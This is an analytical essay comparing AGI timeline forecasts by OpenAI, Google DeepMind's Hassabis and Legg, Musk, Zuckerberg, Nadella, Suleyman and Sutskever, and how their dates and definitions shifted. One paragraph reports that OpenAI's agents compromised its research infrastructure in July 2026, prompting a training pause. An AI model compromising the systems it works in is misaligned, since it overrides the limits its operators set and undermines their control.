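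OpenAI did not publish a test for the intern in advance. About six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* described the intern as a system that could autonomously run experiments, analyze data and make small scientific discoveries. The site was summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, so the wording may not be OpenAI's, but the description shows what an attentive reader could reasonably have expected that spring.

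### How OpenAI judged the intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is easier than what AI Productivity had described, because the system no longer has to work autonomously or discover anything, and a person can choose the task and correct mistakes along the way.

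Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the grade. It also complained that the evidence was mostly about spending, and much of it was. OpenAI reported that its researchers' agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, but an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* put it, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

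How staff behaved was better evidence. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, apparently without moving to another channel run by people. Researchers had no obvious reason to stop asking colleagues unless the agents were giving good answers. However, helping a colleague fix a broken experiment is only part of an intern's job.

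OpenAI also tried to measure success directly, using an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them and excluding those with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but the longest tasks OpenAI discussed in detail take a person four to eight hours. When agents succeeded at those tasks, someone had to intervene at least once in over half of the cases. Those interventions don't disqualify the system, since the definition allows human direction and people correct human interns too. But OpenAI's written account includes no success rate for tasks of "a few days", which are several times longer.

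OpenAI therefore met its first deadline by its own definition. It is doubtful whether it had an intern in September under the more ambitious description from the spring. High-level planning was still a very small share of what its agents wrote.

### What the November figures add

OpenAI published more detailed results on 18 November. Agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks lasting four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

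In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Fitting curves like METR's to the four figures gives a rough estimate of about two doublings in that time, or one every three and a half months, which is twice as fast as METR's long-run trend.

Researchers may also have learned which tasks to give to agents. For this reason, OpenAI warned that its figures do not isolate changes in capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The effect could be large, because success rates varied widely by task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing code to run and serve models.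 If researchers gave them more monitoring and less of that coding, the overall success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

OpenAI's staff valued the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. But The Rundown AI reported that researchers also complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is right, the agents had begun to contribute ideas within a couple of months of OpenAI's announcement, which is more than its September definition of an intern requires.

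The second goal is not yet due. If task lengths kept doubling every three and a half months, then by March 2028 agents would complete about 35% of tasks that take a person three to six weeks. That would be a large improvement, but well short of reliably handling entire research projects, which often take months. To meet its goal, OpenAI would need either faster progress than this trend or a looser definition of the goal.

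OpenAI might also choose to go more slowly. In July 2026 it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. It has said it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it will slow or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable. Pachocki published an essay on the dangers the same day the company announced its intern, and said he hoped the industry would slow down. A delay past March 2028 would therefore not necessarily mean OpenAI had been wrong about the technology.

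### Are the new goals easier to check?

Willison (2026) joked that recursive self-improvement was OpenAI's "new AGI". The research goals are more precise than Altman's statements about AGI. Each has a target month, and OpenAI had to say something when the first deadline came. It also published figures that were not especially flattering, such as a 65% failure rate when agents worked unaided on tasks of four to eight hours. Altman's prediction of AGI during Trump's term could not have been tested in a comparable way, because he had said himself that people would call very different systems AGI.

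OpenAI's claims have become harder for outsiders to check, even though they are easier to state precisely. Anyone can give a public model ordinary office work and see whether it outperforms people, which is roughly what the Remote Labor Index does. Only OpenAI can see how its agents perform on its own research, with its own tools and unreleased models. OpenAI also chose which tasks to count, and an AI judged the results.

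OpenAI could solve much of this problem by publishing a clear definition in advance, and it still has time to do so for the March 2028 goal. In September it described the automated researcher as a system that "can work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment". Agents that supply insights for training the next model arguably do that already. The October 2025 livestream had led reporters to expect a system that could run whole projects by itself. OpenAI could declare the second goal met at almost any time unless it specifies how long those projects must be, how often the system must succeed and how much help the system may have.

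## Google DeepMind: a window around 2030 that later moved closer

Hassabis kept using the term AGI and giving dates for it while Altman was losing interest in the term. In 2025 Hassabis put AGI around 2030 or in the early 2030s, several years after the early 2027 date Anthropic had in mind. By October 2026 he was saying it was two to three years away, or late 2028 to late 2029. His co-founder Shane Legg, who uses a less demanding definition of AGI, has kept his own date roughly the same since 2009.

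### Hassabis's high bar

Hassabis told the podcaster Harry Stebbings, in a spring 2026 interview that Versolexis transcribed, that he wants AGI to have all the cognitive abilities of the human mind because the brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible.

Such a system has to be both consistent and inventive. Hassabis calls current models "jagged intelligences" because they can answer a hard question brilliantly and then fail at something elementary when the wording changes slightly. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, he suggested testing consistency with tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then having a few hundred of the world's best experts spend a month or two looking for an obvious flaw. As evidence of invention, he wanted several remarkable achievements in different fields. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program,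 played a famously original move in 2016, but Hassabis wants a system that could invent a game as deep and elegant as Go.

Another of these achievements would be a new theory in physics. Hassabis proposed testing for this by training a model only on what people had written up to a certain year, then seeing whether it could work out what Einstein did next. In July 2025 he set the cut-off at 1900 and required both special relativity (1905) and general relativity (1915). In a later version, which Aperture quotes, the cut-off is 1901 and the model only has to match Einstein's work of 1905. In October 2026, Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* described the best-known version, which has a cut-off of 1911 and requires only general relativity.

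The 1911 test is much easier than the 1900 one. By the end of 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and predicted that gravity bends light, so the model would have to cover four years of his progress instead of fifteen. Success would still be extraordinary, but it would convince people only if the researchers could show that the training data contained no later physics. A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models learn from, and the model might fail because it was trained on too little text.

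Hassabis has always treated the test as one sign of AGI among several, so he did not change his definition of AGI when he changed the year in the test. He also kept that definition when he moved his forecast date. In July 2025 and again in January 2026, he said AGI would need to be consistent and inventive. In October 2026 he still thought it would differ from existing models by thinking consistently and having original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026).

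### The missing breakthroughs

A few weeks before GPT-5 came out, Fridman asked Hassabis whether AI progress might hit a wall. Hassabis saw plenty of room to improve models by scaling them up, but he thought it was "kind of 50/50" whether scaling existing methods would be enough for AGI. He said DeepMind was putting perhaps half its resources into scaling and half into new ideas.

His example of the difference was AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves computer programs. It had found faster ways to multiply matrices because researchers gave it a precise goal. An instruction such as "make a better version of yourself" would have been too vague. Hassabis doubted that such a system could have invented the transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that today's language models use.

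In September 2025, a month after Altman had compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert, Hassabis dismissed talk of "PhD intelligences" as nonsense in an interview published as The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). He said the models had some PhD-level skills but still made mistakes in school mathematics. But he did not think progress was stalling.

The gap Hassabis mentioned most often was continual learning. A language model largely stops learning when its training ends. It can use the information a person gives it, but it does not build up experience in a job as a new employee would. Developers have partly compensated by letting models take in more text at once, which Hassabis considers a brute-force solution. A million tokens, the small units in which models process data, hold only about 20 minutes of live video, according to Aperture. The brain seems to learn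 continually by replaying the day's memories during sleep and adding some of them to what it already knows. Legg has described a similar design for AI, which would store new information in a separate memory and later train some of it into the model.

Hassabis told Stebbings that AI also needed better memory and the ability to plan over long periods. At Davos in January 2026 he thought AGI was one or two breakthroughs away, according to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026). By the spring he again put the odds that anything was missing at 50/50. He also conceded to Stebbings that language models' early pace of almost doubling in performance with each generation had to slow down at some point, but said the returns from scaling were still "very substantial".

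### "Five to ten years"

In May 2023, Hassabis said human-level AI could be "just a few years" away, according to *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023). The claim was again hedged with "could", so it committed him to little.

Hassabis made his best-known forecast of 2025 at a press briefing in London that March. CNBC reported in its headline that human-level AI would arrive in five to ten years. Hassabis had been more cautious, saying that many of the missing capabilities would come to the fore over that period and that "we'll start moving towards" AGI. He later used the same interval as a forecast for AGI itself, although his words at the briefing, taken literally, gave no date for it.

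In April, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. They were highly uncertain about timing but found it "plausible" that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. By this they meant an AI that matched the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is well above Legg's minimal AGI but doesn't require Einstein's level of ability. "Plausible" could mean a probability far below 50%. They were arguing that DeepMind should have safety measures it could put in place quickly, and for that argument, arrival by 2030 only had to be too likely to ignore.

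Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, expected AGI sooner than Hassabis did. In February he had told staff that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot". When an interviewer at Google's developer conference in May asked the two men whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030, Brin said before and Hassabis said just after. Neither named a year, so they may have disagreed by only a year or two.

In July, Hassabis told Fridman there was a "sort of 50% chance" of AGI in the next five years, "so by 2030 let's say". This was his clearest forecast of the year and is the best baseline for judging his later statements, because it gives both a probability and a year.

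Hassabis still used the looser phrase, five to ten years, in September and again in a December interview with Axios, which TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen* summarizes. In March the phrase had meant March 2030 to March 2035. By December that window had moved nine months later, although the wording was the same. The December estimate also conflicts with what he told Fridman, because if AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2030, about half the probability falls before the window opens in December 2030.

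The same thing happened early in 2026. In a conversation with Amodei at Davos, published by the World Economic Forum, Hassabis said he was on much the same timeline as his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. A month later, at the AI Impact Summit in India, he said five to eight years, which meant February 2031 to February 2034. The far end of the window was closer than before, but the near end was later than in any of his previous estimates. He was probably using a round interval without working out the dates, rather than having become more pessimistic in four weeks.

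### When the date really moved

Hassabis told Stebbings that there was "a very good chance" of AGI within five years. Asked whether that was closer than he used to think, he replied, "Not really." He said that when he and Legg founded DeepMind in 2010, they predicted AGI would take about 20 years, and he thought they were "pretty much on track".

The first clear change came in May 2026, when Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that Hassabis still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible. In the same week, he told an audience at Stanford that AGI would perhaps arrive in "2030 plus or minus a year" (McDowell, 2026, correcting the automated transcript's "20, 30").

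This remark changed as other outlets repeated it. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, places the Stanford talk in June and gives the forecast as three to five years, with an error of no more than one year. Three to five years is a fair conversion, since 2029 to 2031 was about that far away, but adding a one-year error counts the same uncertainty twice.

Over the summer Hassabis told Semafor that AGI was two to five years away, according to The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*. In another interview that summer, after he changed jobs in August, he put the odds of AGI by 2030 at roughly 50%, The AI Corner reported. He had given Fridman the same estimate a year earlier.

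In October he told The Wall Street Journal, "It's soon. I'm updating nearer and nearer." He now expected AGI in two to three years.

| When and where | Wording | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, London briefing | Five to ten years | March 2030 to March 2035 |
| May 2025, with Brin | Just after 2030 | Early 2030s |
| July 2025, Lex Fridman Podcast | 50% in five years, "so by 2030" | Even odds by about mid-2030 |
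| December 2025, TeamDay | Five to ten years | December 2030 to December 2035 |
| January 2026, Davos | 50% by the end of the decade | Even odds by about 2030 |
| February 2026, India | Five to eight years | February 2031 to February 2034 |
| Spring 2026, Versolexis | "Very good chance" within five years | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026, McDowell | 2030 plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| Summer 2026, The AI Corner | Two to five years | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 |
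| August 2026, The AI Corner | About 50% by 2030 | Even odds by 2030 |
| October 2026, Kanchwala | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

After March 2025, the middle of Hassabis's window moved almost three and a half years earlier, from September 2032 to April 2029. Only about 15 months of that shift came after his July 2025 forecast. The shift from July is the fairer measure, because he gave a probability then, while in March he was hardly giving a date for AGI.

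Even 15 months may overstate how far Hassabis's date moved. He did not attach a probability to "two to three years", and if he meant the most likely period, his median could still be later. But he did say that he was updating, and his whole October window falls before 2030, as Brin had predicted. He has therefore moved his date closer without redefining it, and it has not yet arrived.

### Legg's minimal AGI

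Legg was forecasting human-level AI before DeepMind existed. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reported that he expected it around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. At the end of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of late dates. Its most likely year was 2025 and its mean was 2028, which puts the median at about 2027.

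His predictions about intermediate steps were less accurate. In 2009 he expected computers capable of 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second to be commonplace by 2020, but no supercomputer in the standard ranking reached that speed until 2022. In 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic and mostly learned vision, hearing, movement and language. Among the early candidates, DeepMind's Gato came closest. It could chat, caption images and control a robot arm, but it appeared in 2022, more than two years late.

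Legg nevertheless kept his 2028 estimate. He told Patel in 2023 that he still gave AGI a 50% chance by that year, as JD Supra noted, and in December 2025 he gave the same odds for minimal AGI. In Google DeepMind: The Podcast's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he said minimal AGI might take one year or five, and guessed "probably about two or so".

Legg sets the bar for minimal AGI at typical human ability because he thinks a higher bar would exclude many people who everyone agrees have general intelligence. To test for this, he would first give a system thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, a team with full access to its inner workings would spend a month or two looking for an ordinary mental task it could not do. Hassabis proposed a very similar procedure, but his experts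 would also look for failures at things only exceptional people can do.

In December 2025 Legg thought AI was still bad at learning new skills over time and at visual reasoning. A model might judge a distant blue car to be smaller than a nearby red one because the blue car took up less of the picture, or miscount the lines meeting at a point in a diagram. He knew of no fundamental obstacle to fixing these problems but expected a long tail of such failures.

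Legg has predicted the same date since at least 2023, when he was already using this lower standard. His prediction may also be unchanged since 2009, but that depends on what he meant then by "human level", and he admits that he perhaps should have defined AGI when he proposed the term. If he originally meant something closer to full AGI, he has kept the year but lowered the standard.

Keeping the same date also required Legg to become more optimistic. Each year that passes without AGI rules out some of the early dates on a curve like the one he gave in 2011, so the median of the remaining dates moves later. By the end of 2025 that median would have been in 2030, but Legg was still saying 2028.

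On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, Digg reported. The rise from 50% a year earlier is larger than it looks because the time left had shrunk from two years to 13 months. If the chance is the same every month, his estimate rose from about 3% a month to about 8%.

Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder. In December 2025 that put full AGI between about the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis's dates were similar, so the two founders mostly disagreed about what to call AGI. They seem further apart now. Hassabis's October 2026 window ends in October 2029, so a gap of at least three years would require minimal AGI to have existed by October 2026. Legg did not think it did. Either Legg has since shortened the gap, or Hassabis expects AI to go from ordinary to exceptional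 ability much faster than Legg does.

### Why the cautious forecasts moved closer

In 2025, Hassabis's AGI forecasts were less aggressive than Amodei's, but he later moved his date earlier, while Amodei moved his later. Part of the reason is that Amodei had named dates so early that there was little room to move them any earlier. A forecast centered on 2030 could move either way, and AI then improved faster than most people had expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic, while experts and the public had expected too little. On that evidence, the best forecast in 2025 was between Amodei's and the experts'. Hassabis and Amodei have since moved toward the same period, around 2028 and 2029.

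Hassabis's dates were also unusually sensitive to his uncertainty about whether AGI needs new breakthroughs. If AGI would take three years with existing methods and ten if those methods are not enough, someone who thinks the two cases equally likely can reasonably say "three to ten years". If a year of strong progress with existing methods then raises the odds of the first case to 80%, they will start saying "about three", even though their estimate for each case is the same as before.

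His explanations in 2026 fit this account. He told Axios in May he was increasingly confident the industry had found the right technical path. At Stanford he said agents had become useful in people's work that year and that several things he had expected to take longer were already coming together. He also called coding agents "soft self-improvement" because they made the engineers who build AI more productive.

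In June, Kostov's *Google DeepMind CEO, Demis Hassabis, on AGI by 2030* summarized an interview in which Hassabis still listed memory, consistency, continual learning and an understanding of the physical world as unsolved. He seems to have shortened his forecast because he expected researchers to solve these problems sooner, perhaps with AI's help.

He may also have wanted to sound more urgent. In May he said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", and he told Axios that he had chosen such terms partly to make governments and economists prepare. That aim gave him a reason to emphasize the near end of his range, which could explain some of the change between August, when he gave even odds of AGI by 2030, and October.

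Google's own results gave Hassabis less reason to bring the date forward. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and that several top researchers had left for rivals. Google's schedule alone would have given him grounds to push his date back. On 5 August he gave up running DeepMind to focus on AGI, becoming its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) described the move as part of a major restructuring. Yet he wrote that day that AGI felt "close at hand", according to *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (9to5Google, 2026). The progress that most plausibly changed his mind was happening at least partly at OpenAI and Anthropic.

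## Musk, Zuckerberg, Microsoft's leaders and Sutskever

Elon Musk predicted an earlier date for AGI than Amodei, Altman or Hassabis did, and that date has already passed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft gave no date. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, gave a range spanning 15 years.

### Musk's 2025 deadline

In March 2024 Musk posted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", as the Inquirer reported in *Elon Musk* (2024). In an April interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he guessed that this would happen "probably around the end of next year", according to Fortune (2024). Fortune warned that his forecasts are often premature, especially about things he is selling. In the same interview he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and expected it "next year, within two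 years", according to HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla’s Musk* (2024). He was therefore predicting AGI by the end of 2025, or by April 2026 at the latest.

Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes Musk's reasoning that the computing hardware devoted to AI was growing tenfold every year, and perhaps every six to nine months, while software kept improving too. Musk didn't say how much hardware an AI would need to be smarter than a person, so his growth rate gives no more reason to expect AGI in 2025 than in 2028.

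Musk's forecast was wrong. AI could already recall more facts than any one person when he made it, so he must have meant something harder. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored only 57% on the AGI test by Hendrycks and colleagues, and the best AI agent succeeded on just 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The forecast was also wrong by its later limit of April 2026, because even in November 2026 the best model still failed on most of those projects.

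"Probably" can mean little more than 50%, so one miss would not show that Musk is a bad forecaster, but his next forecast makes him look worse. On 31 August 2026 he posted that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He did not mention the old deadline, and Marcus complained that he had "quietly" pushed it back by two years. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars on each forecast and never got a reply. The new milestone is at least as demanding as the old one, so Musk has moved his date without redefining what he was predicting.

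He has also moved his date for AI overtaking all people combined. In April 2024 he expected this within five years, by April 2029. In July 2026 he told The Economist it would take roughly five more years, according to SmokingJoe's (2026) forum summary, *Elon Musk on AI*. The date had slipped by about 27 months in the 27 months between the two forecasts. The headline of Ingham (2026), *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, doesn't mention that he meant all people combined, which makes it look as if he no longer expected AI to overtake individual people sooner.

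### AGI and Grok 5

On 17 September 2025, Musk posted that xAI had "a chance of reaching AGI" with Grok 5, its next major model, and that he had never thought that before. Grok 5 was then due by the end of the year, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI*.

At an investment conference on 14 November, Musk put the chance that Grok 5 would be AGI at about 10%, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Around the same time, he boasted that the model, due in the first quarter of 2026, would be the smartest AI in the world by a wide margin on every measure. If even that model had only a 10% chance of being AGI, AGI by the end of 2025 was very unlikely, and Musk had in effect abandoned his forecast six weeks before it came due.

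By 7 December 2026 xAI had still not released Grok 5. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports that in September a user asked Musk how close the smaller Grok 4.8 would be to AGI, and he replied that it would be Grok 5. He gave no probability this time. On 10 November he conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. He thought Grok 5 should beat it, perhaps in two or three months (January or February 2027).

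Beating Opus 5.5 would be a much smaller achievement than AGI, since Opus 5.5 succeeded on only about 21% of the Remote Labor Index projects. The way Musk uses his computers also suggests that he is less confident than he sounds. According to 新智元, filings by his company SpaceX show that the supercomputer training Grok 5 also supplies computing power to Anthropic, under agreements covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips. If Musk expected his next model to be AGI, he would have a strong reason to keep those chips, unless he badly needed the money.

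| Musk's forecast | Due | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March and April 2024: AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025, or April 2026 at the latest | Missed |
| April 2024: AI exceeds all people combined | April 2029 | Moved to about July 2031 |
| September 2025: "a chance" of AGI with Grok 5 | End of 2025 | Missed, because Grok 5 is not out |
| November 2025: about a 10% chance of AGI with Grok 5 | First quarter of 2026 | Release moved to early 2027 |
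| August 2026: AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

Musk's latest date is much less of an outlier than his first. It is only about a year earlier than Amodei's expected date, which is now around 2028, and the start of Hassabis's range, October 2028.

### Zuckerberg's superintelligence "in sight"

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs on 30 June 2025 and put Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, in charge of Meta's AI work. In an internal memo obtained by Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight". A month later, Meta's public letter *Personal Superintelligence* described it as "now in sight".

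Zuckerberg gave no date in the letter. He expected AI to improve all of Meta's existing systems "in the coming years", and he thought the rest of the decade would probably decide whether superintelligence empowers individuals or replaces large parts of society. The second claim suggests he thought superintelligence was fairly close, but it could still be true if superintelligence arrived in 2035, since companies and governments could settle its direction well before then.

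Zuckerberg also did not define superintelligence. The word usually means AI that is much better than the best people at virtually everything, though Fortune (2025) called the term vague. He described an assistant that knows its user well, helps them pursue personal goals and be a better friend, and runs on glasses that capture what the user sees and hears. An AI could do all of this without being better than people at science or at most jobs. Meta could therefore claim to have achieved personal superintelligence by releasing a popular assistant.

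Zuckerberg's one factual claim in the letter was that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", slowly but undeniably. He included no measurements, so outsiders could not check it. Anthropic and OpenAI later published figures on how much of their research AI was doing. Those figures make his claim more plausible but are weak evidence about Meta.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly disagreed with this optimism, even though Meta's chief executive was saying that superintelligence was in sight. LeCun argued that companies would not reach human-level AI by making language models bigger, and that AI would have to learn how the physical world works, as animals and children do. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Patel, Sutskever recalled LeCun's argument that people learn to drive after about ten hours of practice,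 far less than an AI needs. LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company based on his own approach.

### Nadella's growth test

In *Satya Nadella*, from February 2025, Patel asked Microsoft's chief executive what the company would do with all its AI if its AI revenue grew tenfold, to $130 billion. Nadella answered that people should look at economic growth first. He said that an AI company declaring it has reached AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%".

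World output normally grows by around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 10% it would double in a little over seven. Nadella chose 10% because people compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, and he thought they should then expect similar growth. He was loose about the threshold and also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for rich countries. In December 2026, world growth was far below 10%.

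Nadella's test has the advantage of using growth figures published by governments rather than by AI companies. But growth measures AI's effect on the economy, which can lag far behind its capabilities. Amodei expects such a lag, so his forecast could come true years before the growth figures reflected it.

Nadella also objected to defining AGI as AI that automates all cognitive labor. Once an agent sorts his email, he said, he has the new job of reviewing the three drafts that matter, and if AI learns to do that, there will be "a third thing". Patel replied that horses are still useful in places but nobody employs millions of them any more. Nadella answered that society has valued this narrow kind of work for only about 200 years and could come to value something else. Even if so, people might not be better than AI at the new work. If every automated task creates one that only people can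 do, AGI by this definition can never arrive, but Nadella gave no evidence that this pattern must continue.

Nadella's investment plans are a better guide to his timeline. Patel suggested that anyone who expected an extra $10 trillion of output a year should be spending $800 billion on computing, ten times what Microsoft was spending. Nadella preferred to keep spending in step with demand. He expected the industry to overbuild, and was "thrilled" at the prospect of leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028 as prices fell. Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in those same years, which would surely make computing power more valuable.

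Nadella also had a commercial reason to belittle self-declared milestones, because under its contract at the time, Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's models if OpenAI declared AGI. But he remained skeptical after the two companies changed that clause. In another interview late in 2025, he doubted that a single model would learn every job in the economy, and compared models to databases, since companies use many kinds of them.

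### Suleyman's 18 months

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg, runs Microsoft's AI division and has been much more willing than Nadella to give dates. In December 2024 he said that AGI could not be built on Nvidia's GB200 chips, then the newest, but would be plausible within "two to five generations" of hardware, Windows Central reported. He contradicted Altman, who had said current hardware was enough.

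Suleyman estimated that this would take five to seven years, which meant December 2029 to December 2031. According to Asia Business Daily's *'OpenAI Investment' MS's Suleyman AI CEO*, he based the estimate on two to five generations of 18 to 24 months each, which gives a wider range of three to ten years. He did allow for ten years, and he called the outcome "plausible", which is a weaker claim than saying he expected it.

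Fourteen months later, in February 2026, he sounded very different, telling the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". He said most tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months" (quoted in The Decoder, *Microsoft AI CEO*), or between February and August 2027. Fortune (2026) treated this as the latest in a series of such predictions from AI leaders.

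He called the goal "professional-grade AGI", according to TechSpot, and said such a system would do almost everything a human professional does. This standard is different from the AGI he had discussed in 2024, but still demanding. Either he thought AI could take over most office work several years before it became AGI in the full sense, or he had become far more optimistic.

In June, Suleyman no longer expected AI to take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months, only to automate the dull parts, according to Okemwa (2026) in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*. In an interview published that month, he still said superintelligence was near, but thought it would redefine jobs instead of eliminating them (Llopart, 2026, *Microsoft AI asegura que la superinteligencia está cerca*).

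Suleyman narrowed his prediction from "most" of a lawyer's tasks to the mundane ones, though he could say that he had always been talking about tasks and never about jobs. The original deadline has not passed, but the original prediction looks unlikely to come true by then. The best agents still often fail at freelance projects, and "fully automated" means much more than succeeding at some of them.

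### Sutskever and the age of research

Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, played a leading role in making large language models work, so his doubts about them attracted attention. In November 2025, Patel asked him how long it would take to build an AI that learns as well as a person and becomes superhuman as a result. Sutskever answered "I think like 5 to 20" years, or between about 2030 and 2045, and gave no probabilities.

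Sutskever said that AI researchers tried many ideas from 2012 to 2020, then spent roughly 2020 to 2025 scaling up pre-training. Companies liked pre-training because spending more on it reliably produced a better model, whereas research might produce nothing. But data for pre-training is finite, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concluded that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers".

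Sutskever thinks the basic problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practices for only 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. He suspected that companies make the problem worse by designing post-training around the tests they want to do well on. This would explain why a model with excellent test scores can fix a bug, introduce another, and then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

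Sutskever considered the objection that evolution gave people a head start. He accepted that it might explain LeCun's driving example, since even a five-year-old has very good vision. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, though their ancestors never needed these skills. He concluded that people have a better way of learning, which AI researchers could in principle discover. He had ideas about how but would not discuss them, so nobody outside his company can assess the most important part of his case. He also admitted that human neurons might do more computing than scientists think, which would make the task harder.

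Sutskever said current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", which sounded like support for the slowdown claim. Within days he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The rapid progress of 2026 is therefore compatible with his view. As his comparison with the overtrained student would suggest, AI did best in mathematics and programming, where companies can give it endless practice with automatic marking. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index fits his view less well, because freelance projects are much more varied, though companies may have trained their models on similar work.

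In the interview, he also predicted that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety once AI began to feel powerful to the people building it. That prediction has held up better than most of the predicted dates. By the autumn of 2026, Amodei was calling for a deliberate slowdown, and OpenAI's chief scientist hoped for one too.

### Which claims can be checked

Suleyman's February forecast is the easiest to check because he named particular professions and a deadline, although someone would still have to decide what counts as a task. Musk's milestones are vaguer, but he set them so high that he clearly missed the 2025 one. Nadella gave a number but no date, and Zuckerberg gave neither a date nor a measure. Sutskever's range will prove wrong if someone builds an AI that learns as well as people before November 2030, or if nobody has built one by 2045.

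Counting missed deadlines would therefore make Zuckerberg look like a better forecaster than Musk, even though Zuckerberg avoided making a forecast and Musk made one that could turn out to be false.

These leaders also disagreed too much for there to be a single "industry timeline" in 2025. Meta's chief executive and chief AI scientist disagreed about whether the industry's main method would work, and Microsoft's two leaders disagreed about whether AGI was worth predicting. Each view also suited the commercial interests of the person who held it, so those interests evidently don't always push company leaders towards early dates. Musk was promoting Grok, and Zuckerberg was recruiting for a new laboratory. Nadella's company rents out computing power whichever model wins, and Sutskever, whose company had raised $3 billion, could not expect to outspend OpenAI on scale.

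## The AI Futures Project: forecasts that lengthened, then shortened

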